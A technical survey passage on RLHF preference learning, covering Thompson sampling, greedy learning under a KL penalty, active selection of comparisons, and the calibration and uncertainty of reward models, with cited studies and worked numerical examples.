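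Thompson sampling needs a prior distribution over reward functions and a way to draw from the distribution as it is updated after each label. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study this for tasks with several steps, where people compare whole sequences of actions. They weight each candidate function by its prior probability times the probability it gives to all the choices so far. They prove that regret grows with √T, but this is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so it assumes that the learner's prior is correct. When Dwaracherla and colleagues ran double Thompson sampling, they used ten ensemble members in place of these draws.

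### Why a penalty for leaving the reference model helps

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a common feature of language-model training can do the same job as a bonus for uncertainty. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they had before training on preferences. The model's goal is then to maximise

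expected reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the model writes, of log(probability under the model / probability under the reference). A small η means a strong penalty. For any reward function R, the best model under this goal gives response a to prompt x the probability

π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) × exp(η R(x, a)) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(η R) lies between 1 and exp(η). Z is an average of such values, so it lies in the same range. The probability of every response therefore stays within a factor of exp(η) of its probability under the reference, in either direction.

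This holds even when the reward estimates are wrong. Suppose the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, and an unlucky start has left the learner with an estimated reward of 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones. With η at 1, the greedy model still writes a long answer 27% of the time, so it can't abandon long answers the way the service without a penalty did.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm repeats these steps:

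1. For a new prompt, the current model writes one response and the reference model writes the other.
2. A rater chooses between them.
3. The learner finds the reward function that makes all the choices so far most probable.
4. It sets the model to the best one for that reward function, using the formula above.

The learner does not measure uncertainty or add a bonus for it. It is greedy because it treats its point estimate as the truth, although the resulting model still samples its responses randomly.

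The penalty also limits the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards to at most η times the average squared error. Without the penalty, a learner that slightly misjudges which answer is better gives the worse one every time and loses the full difference in reward. Suppose the true reward is 0.1 higher for long answers than for short ones, η is 1 and the reference model writes long and short answers equally often. A learner that thinks short answers are better by 0.1 loses 0.005 on the penalised goal. A learner that thinks the two are equally good has half the error and loses 0.00125, a quarter as much.

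This squaring produces the slow growth. Errors in an average typically shrink in proportion to 1/√t, and losses of that size add up to a total that grows with √T. Squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/t, so their total grows with log T. The labels measure errors on responses from the current and reference models, while the loss depends on errors on responses from models closer to the best one. The limit of exp(η) prevents these models from giving the same response vastly different probabilities, so a small average error on the labelled responses means a small average error on the others.

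The bound on regret after T labels, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

regret(T) = O( exp(η) × d × log(N T / δ) )

N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and d measures how often a new comparison can still be unlike all the earlier ones. The O means the formula leaves out constant factors.

Earlier work had reached log T under the Bradley-Terry model with optimism, so the faster rate comes from the penalty, and greedy learning only preserves it. Wu and colleagues also prove a log T bound for raters whose choices don't follow any reward function, such as people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best earlier result for that case used optimism and implied only a √T bound.

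They prove a similar result for labels collected in advance. If the labels cover the kinds of response the reference model produces, the number of labels the greedy learner needs to come within ε of the best model grows as 1/ε. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many labels, rather than the hundred times as many under older bounds, which grow as 1/ε².

### When the guarantee becomes weak

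The factor exp(η) grows very quickly as the penalty gets weaker. The theorem includes only this factor, but the proof for the Bradley-Terry model ends with a larger one, 4η exp(2η + 1).

| η | exp(η) | Factor in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 53 billion |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner can't lose more than 2 per label on the penalised goal. At η = 5, the proof's bound is therefore uninformative until there are at least 600,000 labels, even if d and the logarithm together contribute a factor of only 1. Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on η is necessary or comes only from their proof.

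There is some reason to think greedy learning does get worse when the penalty is weak. Imagine an excellent response with a reward of 1 that the reference model writes once in 100,000 times, while everything else has a reward of 0. At η = 1, the best model would write it about three times in 100,000, so missing it lowers the score on the penalised goal by only 0.000007. At η = 10, the best model would write it 18% of the time, and missing it lowers the score by 0.02, about 2,800 times as much. A greedy learner that wrongly gives this response a reward of 0 will need tens of thousands of comparisons before it is likely to see it. An optimistic learner that assumed the reward might be 1 would write it for about one in six prompts and soon learn its true reward.

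The limit on rewards is also stricter than it looks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if rewards differ by at most 1, no response can have more than a 73% chance of beating another. For raters to agree 95% of the time on some pairs, rewards must range over about 3 points, which changes the factor exp(η) to exp(3η).

The proof also assumes that the true reward function is among the N candidates (realisability), so the theorem doesn't cover a neural network that can't represent what raters want, however many labels it gets. Wu and colleagues assume a finite number of candidates for simplicity and say that standard methods extend the result to infinite classes.

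Their regret counts only the quality of the learned model, not the reference model's responses, which raters also have to read. Liu and colleagues' measure for a service with real users averages the rewards of both responses. Under that measure, regret would normally grow in proportion to T because half the responses come from a model that never improves. The guarantee therefore suits a developer with paid raters better than a service that learns from its users.

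Wu and colleagues compared greedy learning with optimism in small simulations with six possible responses and five features. At η = 1, the regret curves had similar shapes, and the greedy learner's total regret was slightly higher. They also ran the greedy learner alone at η = 2 and 3, and it still converged. They tested no values in the range where the bound becomes very weak. Each round used a new random prompt, which can help a greedy learner even without a penalty.

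### How varied prompts can replace exploration

Bastani and colleagues proved that variation among users can keep a greedy learner from getting stuck. In their setting, the learner sees each user's features, picks one of several options and observes a noisy reward. Each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the user's features, with weights the learner must estimate.

Suppose long answers suit experts and short ones suit beginners. A greedy learner always gives the answer it currently estimates is best. Even if it underrates long answers, it will still give them to the users who seem most likely to want them, and those users' ratings will then correct the estimate. The learner explores without being designed to, because different users make different options look best.

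Their formal condition, covariate diversity, applies to every way of splitting users by whether a weighted sum of their features is positive or negative. The users on each side must be numerous enough, and varied enough in every direction, to estimate all the weights. With two options, the regret of greedy learning then grows as log T, which is the best possible order under their standard assumptions.

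The condition rules out problems like the original example. If all users have a feature with the same value, such as a constant that stands for how much people like long answers in general, a bad estimate of its weight can make long answers look worse for everyone. The learner then stops choosing long answers and gets no more evidence about them. With more than two options, or without covariate diversity, greedy learning achieves the best regret rate only some of the time, and when it fails, regret grows in proportion to T.

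A learner usually can't tell in advance whether the condition holds. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm therefore starts greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate, and switches to a standard exploring method if they aren't. Before the switch, it uses uncertainty only for this test, not to make choices. Bastani and colleagues also cite a large comparison by Bietti and colleagues (2018), in which a greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of other methods on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

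Language-model training also involves varied requests, and this variety may partly explain why random pairs of on-policy responses were hard to beat in online DPO. But the theorem covers separate weights for a few fixed options, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of responses.

### When random questions miss what matters

A learner that doesn't need a bonus to choose its responses may still need to choose its prompts carefully. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem where selecting prompts at random fails. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the difference in their rewards is a weighted sum of their differences in two features. On all but one prompt, the responses differ only in feature one. On the remaining prompt, the first response is lower in feature one but higher in feature two.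 The weights make the first response better on every prompt.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels on randomly chosen prompts, the learner will almost certainly never get a label for the odd prompt. It learns that feature one is good but learns nothing about feature two, so it picks the wrong response on the odd prompt. In the construction, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98%, and the reward lost is log(N − 1), or 9.2.

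The result depends on Das and colleagues measuring failure by the loss on the worst prompt. If all prompts come up equally often, the average loss in this example is only 0.0009. The proof also applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, and it doesn't show that random selection fails on typical collections of prompts. The result matters most when a rare kind of request is important, such as a medical emergency.

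Das and colleagues' own method selects the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain. After one label on an ordinary prompt, it selects the odd one. If the rater prefers the first response both times, as is almost certain here, the maximum likelihood estimate from those two labels has exactly the right relative weights. Das and colleagues prove that under their method the loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They also report better results than uniform sampling with GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.

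### Planning questions before seeing the answers

This method belongs to experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. In a linear model with equal noise in every answer, the features of a question fix how much information its answer will give. Let z be the list of feature differences between two responses. After questions z₁ to z_t, the variance of the predicted reward difference for a pair z is proportional to

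zᵀ V⁻¹ z, where V = z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_t z_tᵀ

This formula doesn't include the answers, so a learner can plan all its questions before asking any. Losey and O'Malley's third robot used the same property to choose its environments.

Suppose 90% of the available pairs differ only in length and 10% only in politeness, each by one unit. Ten random questions will typically include nine about length and one about politeness, which leaves a variance of 1/9 for length and 1 for politeness. Five questions of each kind would leave both variances at 0.2. Random selection would need about 50 questions to get the variance for politeness that low, so planning the questions before seeing any answers reduces the number needed by a factor of five.

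Two criteria are common. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance over all pairs. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which shrinks the whole region of plausible weights.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a choice also depends on how predictable the choice is. Each term in V therefore gets a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. The true probabilities are unknown, so the plan has to be updated as the point estimate changes. Das and colleagues' method therefore needs a best guess plus one matrix that records which questions have been asked. Keeping this matrix is a form of explicit uncertainty tracking, but it is much simpler than maintaining a full distribution over reward functions.

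Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both standard criteria waste labels when the aim is to predict which response is better in every pair. Suppose the learner estimates one reward difference as 2.0 ± 1.5 and another as 0.2 ± 0.6. The criteria favour the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response is better. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm picks the pair with the highest value of

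width of the interval on either side − size of the estimated difference

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so it asks about the second.

They compare the rules on a problem with d separate features and one question for each, where every reward difference is 1 except for one small difference ε. A rule based only on width needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. With 100 features and ε at 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 and 200. The width-only rule selects each question almost equally often in this problem, so random selection would do about as badly.

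Zhao and Jun's second algorithm guarantees a number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is. The main term of this guarantee matches, up to a constant, a lower bound they prove for every reliable method. However, to keep the statistics valid, the algorithm has to collect fresh labels for all the questions from its main phase after it has finished choosing them.

They tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The reward model was a single linear layer on the fixed internal features of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that. Asking about the closest pairs started slowly but nearly caught up.

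This is a gain with human labels, which neither Gleave and Irving nor Zhou and Biyik found. The linear reward model may explain the difference, because its uncertainty is much easier to calculate than a whole network's. When Zhao and Jun used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, their method again did better on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero improvement.

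### Three meanings of "requires"

Whether efficient learning requires uncertainty depends partly on the measure of efficiency, which could be the order of growth, the constant factors or the number of labels needed in practice. The table shows how many labels each of three hypothetical learners needs to reduce its average regret to a target.

| Regret after T labels | Labels for an average of 0.01 | Labels for an average of 0.001 |
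|---|---|---|
| log T | 650 | 9,100 |
| 10 log T | 9,100 | 117,000 |
| √T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first two learners have the same order of growth, but the second needs about 13 times as many labels. At the easier target, the second learner does little better than the one whose regret grows with √T.

Wu and colleagues' theorem shows that a learner with a fixed KL penalty can do without uncertainty as far as the order of growth is concerned. The constants are much less settled, for Thompson sampling as well as for greedy learning. Feng and Fu's bound for Thompson sampling includes a constant that depends on how flat the curve relating reward differences to probabilities can get. They set it to 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but by their own definition it must be at least 4, and it reaches about 150 when rewards can differ by 5. The constant in Zhao and Jun's comparison with the lower bound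 is 19 for true reward differences of up to 5, and about 2,750 for differences of up to 10.

These bounds are too loose to predict how many labels a real system will need. The tenfold saving that Dwaracherla and colleagues measured could come from constant factors alone, which a theorem about log T neither predicts nor rules out. Their learner also picked the best of 100 responses with no KL penalty, so Wu and colleagues' result doesn't apply to it directly. A closer test would train the same language model with greedy, optimistic and Thompson-sampling learners at several penalty strengths and count the labels each needs. Wu and colleagues also call for larger experiments comparing greedy learning with other methods.

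## How accurate the predicted preference probabilities are

Most methods for choosing questions rely on a reward model's predicted probabilities. Experimental design, for example, weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response. If the model predicts 0.95 for a pair that raters split 70–30, the weight is 0.05 instead of 0.21, and the learner may skip a question that is more useful than it appears. So it matters whether raters choose a response 70% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The predictions should be most accurate for comparisons like those in the training data.

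### Why maximum likelihood should get the probabilities right

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, and the model gives A a probability of q. The training loss for one label is −log(probability the model gave to the rater's choice), so the average over many raters is

average loss = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected log loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.7, the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another.

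The argument holds even if each pair has only one label. If 1,000 different pairs each compare a thorough answer with a brief one, and raters choose the thorough answer in 700 of them, a model that detects no other difference between the pairs will learn 0.7. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models that act as judges and write their probability as text. With one vote per comparison and a training reward based on the Brier score, the judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true share of raters who prefer an answer.

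They also trained nine-billion-parameter Gemma judges on 50,000 votes, split into either ten votes on each of 5,000 comparisons or one vote on each of 50,000. The best judge trained on single votes had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the true vote shares, compared with 0.097 for the best one trained on ten votes per comparison. This suggests that new comparisons improve accuracy more than repeated votes do, but the training methods also differed. The votes came from copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people.

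### How single labels and majority votes lead to overconfidence

The argument is about the average loss on new labels, but training minimises the loss on labels already collected. Every label is new to the model on the first pass through the data, while on later passes a large network can start to memorise individual labels. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1, and no second rater's label pulls the prediction back to 0.7.

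Suppose raters split 70–30 on every pair, and the network has memorised its training labels, giving each a probability of 0.95. If it treats a new pair like the most similar training pair, its prediction is right when the raters who labelled the two pairs agree. That happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but the network's confidence is still 0.95. It predicts every training label correctly, so the overconfidence appears only on held-out labels.

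Majority voting makes preference models overconfident even on the first pass through the training data. Many datasets include only the winner of several votes on each pair. If 70% of raters prefer A, a majority of five raters will prefer A 84% of the time. A model trained on these labels learns to predict 84%, which is correct for panels of five but too high for a single rater.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared majority labels with soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response. They trained three-billion-parameter Llama reward models on datasets with several votes per pair and tested them on two public benchmarks. RewardBench's comparisons have a clearly better answer, while PPE-Preference uses votes by ordinary chatbot users. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better and always predicting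 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Training data | Test | Soft labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-Preference | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference | 0.267 | 0.285 |

On users' votes, majority labels made the predictions worse in both cases. Three of the four PPE-Preference scores are also worse than 0.25, although every model picked the winner more than half the time. The difference between confidence and accuracy is clearer with a third dataset, PersonalLLM. Models trained on its soft and majority labels were right 59.2% and 59.5% of the time on PPE-Preference, respectively, but their average losses were 0.73 and 1.25, both worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5.

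### Measuring calibration when the winner is listed first

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that the expected calibration error (ECE) is meaningless if the model's confidence is always taken to be the probability it gives the chosen response. This is an easy mistake to make because preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. A prediction then counts as correct only if that probability is above 0.5, so accuracy is 100% in the bins above 0.5 and zero in the bins below it.

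One remedy is to use the probability of whichever response the model scores higher, and check how often that response won. The other, which Shen and colleagues propose, is to enter each pair twice, once in each order, and check how often the first response won.

Suppose two models each pick the winner in seven of the same ten comparisons. One is calibrated and gives each of its picks a probability of 0.7, while the other is overconfident and gives each a probability of 1.

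| Method | ECE of the calibrated model | ECE of the overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always first | 0.30 | 0 |
| Confidence in the predicted winner | 0 | 0.30 |
| Each pair in both orders | 0 | 0.30 |

When the winner is always entered first, the calibrated model makes seven predictions of 0.7, all counted as correct, and three of 0.3, all counted as wrong, so the gap is 0.3 in both bins. When each pair is entered in both orders, the model makes ten predictions of 0.7, of which seven come true, and ten of 0.3, of which three come true, so both gaps disappear.

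Calibration is also hard to measure on a small test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 100 comparisons in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically have an ECE of about 0.03, so a difference of that size between two models may be due to chance. Entering each pair twice doesn't help, because the second entry adds no new information.

### Benchmarks that leave out disagreement

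Even a correctly calculated expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading if the labels record only the majority's choice. Suppose 75% of raters prefer one response in each of 100 pairs, and a model correctly gives that response a probability of 0.75. Measured against the majority's choices, the model is right in all 100 cases and has an ECE of 0.25. A model that gave the same responses a probability of 0.99 would have an ECE of 0.01, even though its forecasts of individual raters' choices are far worse.

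*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier argument that ECE has no clear definition when annotators really disagree, because no single label is correct. The paper instead compares each prediction with a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. In the example, about 75 of the 100 drawn labels would match, so the first model's ECE would be close to zero and the second's would be about 0.24. This method suits preference models well, since their probabilities are meant to predict what a randomly chosen rater will pick.

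Cleaned labels may also explain part of Fang and colleagues' results. For the MultiPref models, majority labels improved the Brier score on RewardBench and worsened it on users' votes. But accuracy also rose on RewardBench and fell on users' votes, so confidence doesn't fully explain these changes.

### Calibration on held-out human choices

In an early test on human choices in 2022, Anthropic trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot replies. To measure calibration, its researchers held back 35% of the comparisons and plotted how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring reply at each difference in score. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the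 higher-scoring reply a little more often than the models predicted.

Maximum likelihood should produce this result. Anthropic also typically made only one pass through the data, which would have limited memorisation, though the result doesn't show that this was the reason.

The data left out comparisons in which the crowdworker reported only the weakest preference available. The models' calibration on near-ties is therefore unknown, and they may be overconfident there because they never trained on such pairs. The probabilities also describe crowdworkers' preferences, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A prediction of 0.9 could accurately forecast a crowdworker's choice and still not be a good guide to which reply the researchers would prefer.

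### What label noise does to confidence

Shen and colleagues studied how labelling mistakes affect calibration. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on the altered data. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, swapping 30% of the labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086.

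The Bradley-Terry formula explains how worse labels can lower the error. If a response has a probability p of being chosen and 30% of labels are swapped, the probability that the recorded label favours it is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

A probability of 0.95 becomes 0.68, and 0.60 becomes 0.54. Every probability moves towards 0.5 but stays on the same side of it, so in principle the model still picks the same winners, with less confidence. Since the noise lowered confidence without adding information, the fall in ECE implies that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench. This is worrying because the benchmark's clear-cut labels tend to favour high confidence.

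Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as extremely robust to noise, because models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy with 30% of labels swapped. But a model that kept 79% of a peak accuracy of 70% would be right only about 55% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. As the share of swapped labels approaches half, every prediction approaches 0.5, and the model becomes well calibrated but useless for choosing between responses.

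### Newer reward models on public benchmarks

*Calibrated Preference Learning* measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four responses, of which one is correct. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, gives response i a probability of being best equal to

exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + exp(R₃) + exp(R₄))

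Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The top-1 ECE is computed by sorting the probabilities for all four responses into ten bins and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of its responses that were correct.

These values aren't comparable with an ECE for pairs. A model that was certain on every prompt and right on 70% of them would have an ECE of 0.30 on pairs but only 0.15 here, because three quarters of its predictions would be zeros and only one in ten of those would be wrong.

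Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. This tendency was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests that a small slip makes a mathematical answer completely wrong, while relevance and safety vary by degree, which a reward can track more easily.

Part of the overall relationship between accuracy and calibration comes from how the benchmark works. If two models are equally confident and both overconfident, the more accurate one has the smaller ECE. Because the benchmark has one correct response per prompt, it also can't test whether a model assigns the right probabilities when people's preferences split 70–30. A high correlation between accuracy and calibration is therefore weak evidence that the best reward models predict human choices with the right confidence.

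*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger improvement in calibration. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability of preferring A to B is then the probability that A's rating is higher:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

A second version also learns from labels that classify each response as bad (ratings of 1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). The table shows the results on RewardBench for models with 32 billion parameters.

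| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Rating model trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Rating model with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The researchers calculated these ECE figures by grouping the nine ratings into bad, normal and good and comparing them with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so the figures don't measure preference probabilities. The best version had trained on the same three categories, which gave it an advantage. The baseline was an ordinary language model, not a standard reward model.

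Higher accuracy accounts for most of the improvement. If each model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96%, 92% and 96%. The best version would then be about as confident as the baseline but right more often. But adding the quality labels lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench's usual test, which is choosing the better of two responses.

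### Whether reward models recognise disagreement

A model can have an ECE of zero while giving every pair the same confidence, so good calibration doesn't show that its confidence is lower on pairs people disagree about.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on two datasets in which several people rated each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and few looked like careless labelling. In one example, one response gives 356 words of advice on choosing a necklace and the other gives 53.

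Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested whether small differences in reward could identify pairs of responses on which raters had strongly opposed preferences. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agree. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

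| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, their method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for ratings of 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone didn't help. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label reduced average confidence on MultiPref's high-agreement pairs from 0.79 to 0.67 but didn't make the model better at identifying divisive pairs.

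A single reward per response can't represent some kinds of disagreement. For example, raters might compare a long answer, a copy of it with a spelling mistake, and a short answer. Nearly everyone prefers the long answer to its flawed copy, so the rewards of those two answers must differ by about 3. But if half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the short answer should tie with both long versions, which would require all three rewards to be almost equal. The Bradley-Terry model therefore has to get at least one of these comparisons badly wrong, however many labels it is trained on.

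Giving each response a mean and a variance allows for more kinds of disagreement, but the variance is hard to learn from choices alone. In the Gaussian reward model that Fang and colleagues study, the probability of preferring A to B is

Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) )

where Φ turns a standardised difference into a probability. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine how large the variances are. In their experiments, the plain Gaussian model performed about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, and its means and variances were strongly correlated.

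Their solution adds two labels to some individual responses, recording whether the response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. Two thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the variance. Zhang and colleagues' method may have worked better than the earlier one because it also sets a scale, by assigning fixed ranges of reward difference to ties, slight preferences and strong preferences.

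The extra labels improved accuracy and Brier scores in most of Fang and colleagues' tests. But those labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, so some of the gain may be due to what those models had already learned. For models trained on MultiPref and tested on users' votes, plain Bradley-Terry with soft labels had a Brier score of 0.236, slightly better than 0.239 for the version with labels from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Recording how raters split may therefore provide much of the benefit without a more complicated reward model.

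### What temperature scaling repairs

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues studied in their 2017 paper on calibration. It divides every reward difference by one number, the temperature T:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp((R(B) − R(A)) / T))

Developers choose the temperature that makes held-out labels most probable. A temperature of 2 lowers a prediction of 0.95 to 0.81 and one of 0.73 to 0.62, but leaves 0.5 unchanged. No prediction crosses 0.5, so the model picks the same winners.

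Li and colleagues tested it on their Gemma judge, using the probabilities the judge assigned to its two possible answers. The last row shows results for the judge they trained on single votes with the Brier score.

| Version | Agreement with the majority | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| With temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| Retrained on single votes | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 |

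Temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE than retraining, but retraining gave the better Brier score because it also changed which responses the judge preferred. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about chat, since any value that helps with one makes the other worse. It also can't help a model find pairs that people disagree about, because it doesn't change how the pairs rank by confidence.

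Temperature scaling may make no difference when training a language model with a KL penalty. The best model under that penalty depends on the rewards R only through exp(ηR), where η sets the penalty's strength, so dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as dividing η by T. A developer who tunes the strength of the penalty would reach the same model without calibrating the rewards.

Changing the temperature can change which question infomax chooses. Suppose two ensemble members predict reward differences of 1 and −1 for one pair, and 8 and 2 for another. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 for the first pair and 1.00 and 0.88 for the second, so infomax chooses the first. Dividing the reward differences by a temperature of 4 changes the probabilities to 0.56 and 0.44 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.62 for the second, so infomax chooses the second.

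## Whether estimated uncertainty shows where a reward model is wrong

A reward model can be well calibrated without showing which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose a model predicts, in each of five comparisons, that 0.70 of raters prefer the first response. If the true shares average 0.70, the model is perfectly calibrated on this group, even if four of the five shares differ from 0.70 and those predictions are therefore wrong. Now suppose two ensembles, X and Y, both have an average prediction of 0.70 on every comparison, but the members of X disagree with each other on different comparisons than the members of Y do.

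| True share | Error | Rank by error | Rank by disagreement in X | Rank by disagreement in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of comparisons. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is 0.9 for X and 0.3 for Y, so X is a much better guide to where the model needs labels. Calibration can't distinguish the two ensembles because their average predictions are the same.

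Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have a rank correlation below 1 with the actual errors, because uncertainty describes how large an error is likely to be, and the actual error also depends on chance. If errors are normally distributed and the typical error on one comparison is twice that on another, the more uncertain comparison has the larger error only 70% of the time. If about two thirds of the typical errors lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median, a perfect estimate would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4. A low correlation can therefore mean that the estimate is poor or that the comparisons are all about equally uncertain.

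### Active learning with summaries

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier work that chose comparisons actively while fine-tuning a language model. They started from a small, 417-million-parameter version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and used 92,858 human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts.

The learner could see the summaries but not the labels. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one that looked most informative and received the human label, until it had 4,096 labels. They tested three rules for picking:

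- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.
- The variance rule takes the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most, as infomax does.

Over five runs, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. Stopping at 1,024 labels gave the same result.

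Label noise probably explains why uncertainty sampling failed. Even after training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the labellers only 62% of the time. Uncertainty sampling ranks comparisons by total uncertainty, like the entropy rule that Zhou and Biyik tried, so it tends to pick comparisons that labellers disagree on.

The variance rule should avoid this problem, so something else must explain its failure. The ensemble's disagreement might be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, the rule might use it poorly, or the comparisons might all be about equally informative. The learner also had to choose from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

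### Using a reward model as the source of truth

To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full set of human labels. If the oracle gave a summary a probability of 0.7, the simulated rater chose it 70% of the time. They trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with these simulated labels. Because the labels were drawn from the oracle's probabilities, those probabilities were the true ones, and Gleave and Irving could calculate the error of every prediction.

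They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, which is zero when the two match. They then ranked the comparisons by error and by the variance between members. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so uncertainty explained at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger language models did slightly better. Training each member on a different random half of the labels also seemed to help a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

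The averaged predictions, by contrast, were well calibrated against the human labels, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. The ensemble therefore gave a good estimate of its overall error rate but was poor at identifying which predictions were wrong.

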